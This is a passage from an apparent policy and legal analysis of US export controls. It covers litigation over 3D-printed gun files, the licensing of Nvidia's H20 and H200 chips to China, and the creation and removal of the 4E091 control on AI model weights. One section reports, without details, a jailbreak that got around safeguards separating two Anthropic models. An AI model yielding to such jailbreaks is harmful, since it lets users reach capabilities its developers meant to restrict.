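Nelson looked at how Congress had used the word earlier in the same section. Section 38(a) lets the President "designate" defence articles, and no other provision expressly lets the President remove them. Presidents had nevertheless removed items for decades, and Congress had accepted it. Nelson reasoned that the power to designate must therefore include the power to undo a designation, and that "designation" in section 38(h) must cover removals too. He also pointed to a 1977 executive order that described the power as covering "changes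 in designations", a phrase Obama used again in 2013.

Judge Robert Whaley dissented. In 1981 Congress had required 30 days' notice specifically for removals, but when it barred review of "designation" in 1989, it did not mention removal. Whaley thought this suggested that Congress had meant to treat removal differently from designation. It might sensibly have wanted to stop exporters from suing over controls while still letting courts check whether the government had lifted a control unlawfully. He argued that his reading and the majority's were both plausible, and that courts need clear and convincing evidence before they give up the power to review an agency's decision.

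Whaley has the stronger argument on that last point, although Nelson's opinion is the controlling one. Nelson's reading is coherent, but it depends on an inference about an old power that Congress never spelled out, which is weak support for finding that only one reading is possible.

Whaley also questioned State's candour. The public sent about 3,000 comments before the 2018 deadline, few of them about printed guns, but sent more than 106,000 emails about the files after the settlement became public. Nelson replied that some people had understood the proposals well enough to object in time. The trial court had put the share of comments that objected to freeing the files at about 12 per cent, and a search of the database suggested that it might be as high as 33 per cent.

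All three judges agreed that ECRA barred review of Commerce's rule. Jones had largely accepted this too, and had instead reviewed State's part of the transfer. Nelson also held that ECRA left the government's immunity from suit in place, which made Commerce's decisions "in effect, judicially unreviewable". A year later, in *Changji*, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a less sweeping view and left open review of a narrow set of claims that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers.

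The injunction lapsed on 26 May 2021, according to a Federal Register notice (2021). Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, had asked the new Biden administration to put the files back on the munitions list before then (*Urgent State Department Action to Prevent Publication of 3D-Printed Firearms Files*, 2021). The two lawsuits had kept State's control in place for almost two years and ten months.

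### Why the two rounds ended differently

The trial court ruled for the states in both cases, although the State Department followed a fuller procedure the second time. That procedure weakened the states' claims, since they could no longer point to an admitted failure to notify Congress. But the government won the second case only because the appeals court refused to examine the procedure.

The Ninth Circuit never reviewed the 2019 judgment on the merits. It dismissed an appeal as moot in July 2020, after the final rules had replaced the temporary modification. Under Nelson's reasoning, the court would probably have overturned the judgment, since he wrote that Lasnik had been wrong to treat removals as reviewable.

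One argument that might have saved the judgment is that Congress protected removals from review only after the notice period had run. Nelson described the decision to remove an item as the President's "so long as" the President gives the 30-day notice, and nobody in the 2020 case claimed that the notice was missing. If a state made this argument, the government would answer that section 38(h) contains no such condition, and no court has settled the point.

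Section 38(f) forbids the President to remove an item before a certain day, which comes closer to the clear prohibition *Changji* requires than ECRA's duty to consult does. But a claim based on such a prohibition also fails if Congress has expressly barred review, and Nelson read section 38(h) as expressly barring review of removals.

### Suing over model weights

The gun case shows how fast a challenger would have to move to stop the release of a file. Lasnik acted within a day of the complaint, but the files had already been online since the previous Friday. Nine of them had apparently been available elsewhere online before that. He thought an injunction was still worthwhile because it was unclear how easy those copies were to find. With a large model, a single copy obtained by a capable foreign developer could defeat the purpose of the control.

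A challenger might also not know when to sue. Defense Distributed wanted publicity and announced a release date, which gave the states a deadline and a specific harm to describe to the judge. Lifting the control on model weights mainly freed private transfers, such as a company sending its model to a customer abroad, because companies could already escape the control by publishing the weights. Neither side would have reason to announce a private transfer.

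States would also find it harder to show an injury. A printed gun can turn up in a local courthouse, but a state worried about exported weights would have to argue that some foreign user was likely to use the model against it, for instance in a cyberattack on its hospitals. That is possible, but a judge could easily call it speculative.

Above all, the arguments that worked in Seattle would not be available under ECRA. The act has no 30-day rule for a judge to enforce, and it exempts Commerce from the public comment rules and the ordinary court review that the states relied on. If a court agreed to hear the case, a challenger would have one small advantage over the states, because Congress wrote the duty to consult Defense into ECRA itself and Commerce could not rely on a clause like section 6(c) of the executive order.

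The states could challenge the 2020 transfer in court because it required two rules, one from the State Department to release the files and one from the Commerce Department to take them over. BIS deleted the entry for model weights through its own rule under ECRA, so a challenger would have had no State Department rule to contest.

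## Nvidia's H20 and H200, 2025–2026: easier licensing without removal

In 2025 and 2026 the US government let Nvidia sell China two AI chips that it had blocked, first the H20 and then the much more powerful H200. It did not remove either chip from export controls. Nvidia still had to apply for licences, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy could still examine the applications. There is fairly good evidence that these departments took part in reviewing the licences, but much less that anyone asked them whether the government should start granting licences at all.

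### The H20: a control imposed by letter

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and kept its computing speed low enough to stay outside 3A090. But BIS can also tell a company directly that it needs a licence for a particular product. Nvidia disclosed in a stock exchange filing that on 9 April 2025 the government had told it to get a licence before exporting the H20 to China or the other countries in group D:5, or to companies based there. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). TPP measures neither, so a chip could stay outside 3A090 and still be useful in a Chinese supercomputer, the use the government said it was worried about.

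On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report reprinted by Fidelity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, supported the restriction. It thought Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had very likely broken existing limits on supercomputers by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

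The government changed course within about three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had "assured Nvidia that licenses will be granted" (Kurtenbach 2025, Associated Press). The White House attributed the change partly to China's easing of limits on rare-earth magnet exports. Unless State, Defense and Energy had agreed beforehand, the assurance committed the government to granting the licenses before those departments had finished reviewing the applications.

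In August President Trump offered to allow the sales in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts the government had an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, and suggests that Congress could examine whether the government has authority to take the proceeds. That question is serious because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

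None of these steps amended the regulations, so they did not have to go through the White House's review of draft rules or be reported to Congress as amendments. Nvidia referred only to the US government in its filing and its July announcement, so it is unclear from them whether Defense or State had agreed.

### The President announces the H200 decision

The H200 was a bigger concession, since its computing power is far above the main threshold in 3A090. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that the government would take a 25 per cent surcharge and that other American chipmakers could have the same terms. Kapoor (2025) reported in *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* that Trump said he had reached an agreement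 with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that month to request a briefing on "the evidence and analysis underlying the H200 decision". He was worried that China would get potentially millions of chips generations ahead of what it could make itself. He asked for the briefing by 15 January 2026, and the new policy took effect that day.

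Commerce began processing the applications before it had written that policy. It sent them to State, Energy and Defense for the usual 30-day review, according to The Standard's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*, a Reuters story based on anonymous sources. An administration official said the review was "not some perfunctory box we are checking", as quoted in a version of the story carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. If the agencies disagreed, Trump would decide, according to Freedom 96.9's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*, which is consistent with the last stage of appeal under Executive Order 12981. Commerce was therefore consulting the departments about particular sales after the President had promised to allow them, while the published regulations still presumed denial.

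### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new policy on 13 January and put it into effect two days later as a final rule, without first asking for public comments. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) states that the rule "follows" the President's announcement.

The policy replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used memory bandwidth to control the H20. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips but did not explain in the rule how it chose either threshold.

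Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. BIS still presumes denial if the chip comes from a third country or is going to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, where the government charges a 25 per cent tariff, before sending them to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An import charge probably avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes more easily than a share of export revenue would.

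To get case-by-case review, an applicant must provide the following assurances and information.

| Subject | What the applicant must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| Volume | Exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States |
| American supply | The exports will not delay American orders or divert chip factories from making similar or better chips for American users |
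| Use | The chips are not for military, military intelligence or weapons purposes, and no party to the sale is on the Entity List |
| Customer checks | The buyer's procedures for screening its own customers, and a list of remote users linked to China or seven other places |
| Model weights | A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS |
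| Site security | A description of the physical security where the buyer will keep the chips |
| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States will check every shipment before export |

The volume cap can allow large exports to China. BIS counts American shipments from the chip's launch up to the date of the application, so a model that has been on sale for a long time starts with a large allowance. If American customers had already bought a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 to China at once. BIS also applies the cap to each model separately and sets no limit on the total computing power that China may buy. BIS counts chips in the introduction to the rule and their total TPP in the binding text, but for a single model the two give the same ratio.

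The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It must confirm that the chips are no more capable than the exporter claims, and may do so by testing a sample of each batch. Testing would catch a seller who shipped a better chip than the licence allowed, but it cannot show who will use the chips after they arrive.

The ban on military users depends on definitions in BIS's regulations. The certification does not mention the Defense Department's separate list of what it considers Chinese military companies. A company on that list could therefore still qualify for case-by-case review, and several did.

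BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year. Under the rule, "BIS and reviewing agencies" decide each one.

### Did other agencies review the policy?

The rule does not name any department that BIS consulted about changing the policy. BIS cited section 4813(a) of ECRA as part of its authority but did not mention the duty to consult in the same provision. This does not prove that BIS skipped the consultation, since it did not have to record one. But BIS relied on section 4813(a), so it would have difficulty arguing that the duty did not apply merely because 3A090 stayed the same.

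The best sign that other departments reviewed the rule is a routine line near its end, which classes it as "significant" under Executive Order 12866. The draft should therefore normally have gone through White House review, where other departments could comment. Even if it did, Defense would have been commenting on how to carry out a decision that the President had announced five weeks earlier. No department has published an assessment from before 8 December of what the H200 would do for China's armed forces or its AI industry. A secret assessment may exist, though nobody had done a comparable one when the government raised the computer threshold in 1995.

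### Did they review each licence?

The evidence on individual licences is better, though it suggests that the reviewers worked under pressure. In January 2026, more than a dozen officials were on a call about the conditions for H200 licences when Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told them he was in a meeting with Trump and Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive. "He wants this to go fast," Teter added. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) retells this account from a Semafor report. BIS responded that it often works with companies on licence conditions and that State, Defense, Energy and Commerce sign off on the final versions.

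The conditions under discussion went further than the published rule. Before shipping, sellers would have to know who a buyer's cloud customers were, and they would have to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the first requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia wanted to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips. In early February the government was ready to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the customer checks as drafted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). The conditions were delaying sales that the government had already said it would approve.

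Nvidia also passed the draft conditions to its customers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarises Teter's closed-door testimony from December 2026. According to the summary, he received the draft from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and shared it with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. The Chinese companies suggested edits, and Kessler then asked Teter to explain their position on a call with several US agencies.

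The committee's headline claim that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions goes beyond what its summary supports. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits. Commerce defended the exchange as normal dealings with a licence applicant and said it had resulted in "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions". If the summary is accurate, agencies outside Commerce took part in drafting the conditions, and the companies the conditions were meant to restrain had a chance to influence them.

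The most direct challenge to the quality of the review came in November 2026. Three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he had told staff in some cases to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). Stanciuc had not independently verified the report.

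Approving a licence over objections is not necessarily unlawful, because Executive Order 12981 lets the Operating Committee's chair do so, subject to appeal. An appeal could reach the President, who had already announced that he wanted the sales, so officials at Defense may have seen little point in appealing. No public record shows whether anyone did. The report also does not necessarily contradict BIS's statement that all four departments sign off on the conditions, since a department can help write the conditions for a sale it would prefer to stop.

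### What BIS approved and what arrived

In May 2026 ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler's description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

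Kessler was talking about shipments, but BIS had approved far more chips than had shipped. On 19 November, the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, released licence records under a power in ECRA that allows him to publish normally confidential information. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26 per cent. BIS granted all of these approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, before Kessler testified.

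Four of the buyers were on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. These 272,000 chips were about 31 per cent of the total approved. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had carried out "any serious national security review". His inference is reasonable, but the figures alone don't prove it, because Defense might have reviewed the sales and accepted them with conditions. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that Defense put some buyers on its list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

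Mast could release this list of buyers and quantities only because the chips were still in 3A090 and sellers had to apply for licences.

The records do not show how many chips arrived. Several of the largest orders were marked "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. China had its own reasons to limit the trade because it wanted its technology companies to buy Chinese processors. In August it allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed chips outside the mainland.

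By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reports cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. These controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the 600,000 figure is right, the chips had already been exported and Beijing was keeping them from most of their buyers.

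The estimate of 600,000 stored chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending on 25 October. An H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and at $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

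On 17 November Kress, interim chief executive after Huang's departure, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Some evidence suggests that the conditions were hard to enforce. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. It is unclear whether those chips came from a licensed shipment. The House committee's summary of Teter's testimony says that Chinese customers asked Nvidia to use two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, as go-betweens, and that press reports had described both as fronts for smuggling. When asked about this, Teter questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. It matters under the January rule, which allows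 sales to commercial buyers in China but forbids sales to military ones.

### The case for the sales and the case against

The government argued that American sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so help keep American companies ahead. In January Kessler defended the policy, saying that controls should "evolve with changes in technology". He added that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", meaning that foreign developers would keep building on American products. The Congressional Research Service reports the view that strict controls push China to make its own chips.

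Critics worried more about what Chinese developers could do with the chips. At a hearing the week BIS issued the rule, Mast warned that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead in AI but agreed that better access to American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes. In July the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that small sales were a serious risk too.

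China's rationing of American chips in 2026 weakened the U.S. government's argument. The sales could hold back Chinese chipmakers only if China let its companies buy American chips in large numbers. By rationing them, China could admit enough H200s to help its best AI developers and reserve the rest of the market for its own manufacturers. Rationing also prevented the large influx of chips that critics had feared would reach the mainland that year, although BIS had approved enough for one. The dispute also depended on how much a given number of H200s would add to China's military and AI capabilities. Defense and Energy were well placed to examine that question, but neither side cited a government estimate.

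By the autumn several other departments wanted tighter controls. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* reports that in November Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer supported action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick resisted. One of the companies was Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre business, which has denied wrongdoing. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said that Trump had approved such action three times. A Commerce spokesperson denied the report that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. If the rest of the story is accurate, Commerce could delay a restriction that the President and three departments supported, because Commerce had to put it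 into effect.

BIS tightened other controls that month with its rule on remote access, and members of Congress were pursuing their own bills. In early December 2026 there was still no sign that BIS had withdrawn the January policy. The H200 remained in 3A090, and any new application to sell it to China would again go to State, Defense and Energy. BIS could end the sales by restoring the presumption of denial, without relisting anything, though it could do little about the chips already in Hong Kong.

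## Model weights, 2025–2026: a control created, left unenforced and removed

BIS put the weights of the most advanced AI models on the Commerce Control List in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the control, and deleted it on 19 November 2026. This is the only clear case so far in which the US government has removed an AI item from the list. The H20 and H200 chips, by contrast, stayed under export control even while BIS was approving their sale to China.

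The deletion had little immediate effect because BIS had never enforced the control. Commerce had made the decision that mattered in May 2025, when it told exporters to ignore the entry but did not amend any regulation. There is little public evidence of what the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies thought of either decision.

### What the entry covered

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule put controls on the most advanced chips and on model weights to make it harder for malicious actors to obtain advanced models. The government also wanted allies to keep buying American technology. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned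 that hostile countries were already using AI for purposes such as mass surveillance, and argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

The new entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, applied to closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS counted both the original training and any fine-tuning towards the total. The entry did not necessarily control the rest of a model, such as its architecture and supporting code. BIS believed no existing model met the description but expected the most advanced models to do so soon, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

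Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed would need about a month.

BIS excluded published weights from the control. It also excluded any closed model built on published weights, provided the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. It likewise excluded any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published model. The table applies these tests to hypothetical models, assuming that the largest published model took 2 × 10^26 operations.

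| Hypothetical model | Under 4E091? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, 3 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Above the threshold and larger than any published model |
| The same model, after its developer publishes the weights | No | Published |
| Closed, 1.5 × 10^26 | No | Smaller than the largest published model |
| Closed, built on the largest published model with 1.5 × 10^25 more | No | Extra training is under 10% |
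| Closed, built on the largest published model with 5 × 10^25 more | Yes | Extra training is over 10%, and the total is larger than any published model |

The control excluded models smaller than the largest published one, so whenever a developer published a bigger model, the closed models smaller than it would have dropped out of the entry. This seems to have applied to any developer, so a Chinese company could have narrowed an American export control by publishing its own weights, and no American agency would have reviewed the change.

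The exclusion still made sense, since there is little point in requiring a license to export a closed model when anyone can download a comparable one. But training computation is only a rough guide to capability, so a closed model considerably more capable than a published one would still have been exempt if it had taken less computation to train.

Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world. BIS would normally refuse one unless the weights were going to one of 18 close partners, and even there it was stricter with companies whose headquarters or parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also wrote a foreign-product rule, which extended US jurisdiction to weights trained abroad on certain chips and servers subject to the EAR. Without that rule, a foreign company could have trained a model on Nvidia chips in its own country and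 sent the weights to China without needing a BIS licence.

The control would have given the government a say over where the most valuable copies of American models were kept, because it would have applied when a company copied its own model to a foreign data centre to serve customers nearby. Such transfers are more common than sales to Chinese rivals, since few developers would sell a rival the weights their business depends on. The control would have done little about theft, because someone stealing a model would not apply for a licence.

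### The announcement of May 2025

BIS had set 15 May 2025 as the deadline for companies to comply with the new requirements and for the public to comment on them. On 13 May Commerce announced that it was rescinding the whole rule, arguing in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation.

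The announcement affected chips and weights differently. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) noted that BIS did not plan to change the older controls on advanced chips. A company therefore still needed a licence to ship an H100 to China. Model weights had no older entry, so once BIS stopped enforcing 4E091, no control aimed at them was in effect.

ECRA's duty to consult does not mention declining to enforce a rule, so Commerce could argue that it had not changed the list and did not have to consult anyone. A department that objected could reply that telling every exporter to disregard an entry is a decision about what the list contains. That describes the effect fairly, but the statute's wording favours Commerce. The duty to notify Congress did not apply, because it covers amendments to the regulations and Commerce had not yet amended any.

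Courts are reluctant to review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. The Court left open whether they could review a general policy so extreme that the agency abdicates its legal duties. Refusing to enforce an entire rule against anyone is closer to that than passing over a single violation. But *Heckler* was about review under the Administrative Procedure Act, from which ECRA exempts BIS, so this possible exception probably wouldn't help a challenger.

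The announcement was weaker than a repeal because Kessler's instruction applied only to BIS enforcement officials, and he or a successor could have withdrawn it at any time. The Justice Department, which prosecutes criminal violations of export law, had not promised to leave the control unenforced.

BIS could have suspended the entry more formally, as it did later that year with a rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), a final rule published in the Federal Register, stayed the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 and gave an end date. BIS later published an extension to 10 January 2027, which appears among the documents in PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). Such a stay amends the regulations, so Commerce must notify Congress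 and finds it harder to deny that it must consult other departments. BIS did none of this for model weights and set no end date.

### Two models controlled by letter

On 12 June 2026, with 4E091 still unenforced, Commerce ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain export licences before making its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, available to any foreign person anywhere. This control was much broader than 4E091 but applied only to those two models. Commerce imposed it in an unpublished letter and reportedly relied on ECRA and on BIS's rules about military-intelligence uses, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

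The government was reacting to a report of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that separate Fable from the more dangerous Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. Because the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the company, Anthropic shut off customer access to both models.

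Commerce's order went beyond 4E091, which covered only transfers of the weights themselves. Customers normally use a closed model over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS had long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, so long as they cannot download it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Commerce never published the letter, so it is hard to judge how the department reconciled its order with that position.

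Commerce restored access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the control on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it. Anthropic announced that the decision covered both models, though the National Law Review reported that Mythos remained available only to approved American institutions. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had worked with the company "to ensure alignment across the US Government", but he didn't name the agencies. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register.

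Commerce had never put the two models on the control list by name, so lifting this order did not remove anything from the list. The decision is still relevant here because a department that Commerce left out of it would have had no draft rule to comment on and no published text to cite afterwards.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, meaning it would take effect before the public commented on it. The rule removed 4E091 on 19 November, and a 60-day comment period opened the same day.

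Most of the rule tightens controls on chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. Operators already renting out this much power to such companies had 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

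About 750 H100s add up to 12 million TPP. Even at full theoretical speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit BIS set is far below the scale at which companies train the largest models.

Before the rule, exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added five countries, mostly in South-East Asia, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. It exempted American companies operating there if their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS also made it harder for chip factories to show that an advanced chip made for certain foreign designers is not a controlled data-centre chip.

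The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091 and its foreign-product rule. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS nevertheless kept the worldwide reach of the foreign-product rule for chips and one of the January 2025 licence exceptions, for companies that use the chips in manufacturing. The repeal's drafters had therefore gone through the old rule piece by piece, and are unlikely to have dropped the control on weights by accident.

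BIS has given little public explanation for dropping 4E091, the control on model weights. Its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes the repeal as formalising what the agency had announced in May 2025. The Vanguard USA reported that BIS also wrote in the rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That helps explain why the repeal would disrupt nobody, but it is not a reason to leave weights uncontrolled. Neither A&O Shearman nor the National Law Review reports a separate reason for deleting 4E091.

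There was a case against the control. In July 2026 the Commerce Department's AI evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If that is the size of the gap, a control on American weights protects a lead of only months. Developers also already guard their best models for commercial reasons.

BIS was, however, tightening its chip controls to protect the same lead. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) points out that BIS now treats remote access to computing power as possibly equivalent to shipping the chips to China. Companies rent that power largely to train and run models. It is odd to control the rental and not the finished model, which the recipient can keep and copy. The data-centre control covers part of this gap, but only in cases involving a foreign data centre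 that uses American chips.

The wording also makes the deletion hard to spot. BIS wrote "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", so Holland & Knight describes 4E091 as a control on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights". The new term covers more than superhuman systems. BIS defined even "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products to online shoppers, as "SI tools", though it exempted them. The State Department had ordered the same term in its official communications the month before, according to a headline carried alongside *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026).

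The deletion attracted little political attention. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar, who had questioned the H200 decision a year earlier, welcomed the rule and discussed chips but did not mention weights.

### A rule that BIS attributed to others

BIS announced its rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, although the 132-page document was issued in Kessler's name. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule in this way. He thought this might mean coordination between agencies had broken down, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*.

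The removal had to come from Commerce, because ECRA gives the Treasury no power to issue export rules or to order Commerce to issue them. The President has that power, and the National Security Council can pass on the President's instructions. The most natural reading is that the White House decided, Treasury did much of the drafting and Commerce signed. Other parts of the government seem to have acted through a reluctant Commerce, whereas the usual worry about removals is that Commerce will act without consulting anyone else.

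This doesn't show whether Commerce consulted Defense, State and Energy, as ECRA requires. The secretaries of all three are members of the National Security Council by law, so they may have discussed the rule there. But "National Security Council" can also mean the council's staff, who can work on a draft without convening the members. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a small group inside the administration was working on the rule.

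State probably knew about the rule. Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, so the official overseeing the council's staff also ran the department. (The rule's requirement to consult one official or the other before adding countries therefore came down to consulting one man.)

The Defense Department's position is harder to determine. Hegseth favoured action against companies suspected of diverting chips, and it would be surprising if nobody had asked his department about a rule with that purpose. But his views on chips don't show what the department thought about model weights, or whether anyone asked. The public statements about the rule don't cover either question for Defense, Energy or the intelligence agencies.

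It is also unclear who wanted the deletion. BIS attributed the whole rule to Treasury and the council, but the repeal had been Commerce's own plan since May 2025, and Treasury's drafters may simply have carried it over. If Defense saw the draft and disliked the part about weights, it could have objected only by holding up a chip control it presumably wanted. By then the entry had gone unenforced for a year and a half, so an objection would have preserved little.

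The administration had a working channel for interagency comment that year, whether or not it used that channel in November. Commerce sent its abandoned chip rule through the White House regulatory office in February, but according to Tom's Hardware, a US official told Reuters that the draft never got beyond an early stage.

WilmerHale questions whether ECRA lets BIS control the rental of computing power, since BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have expressly given it that authority. Deleting 4E091 doesn't raise the same doubt, because Commerce's power over the list plainly covers removals.

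### Megaspeed and "the pen"

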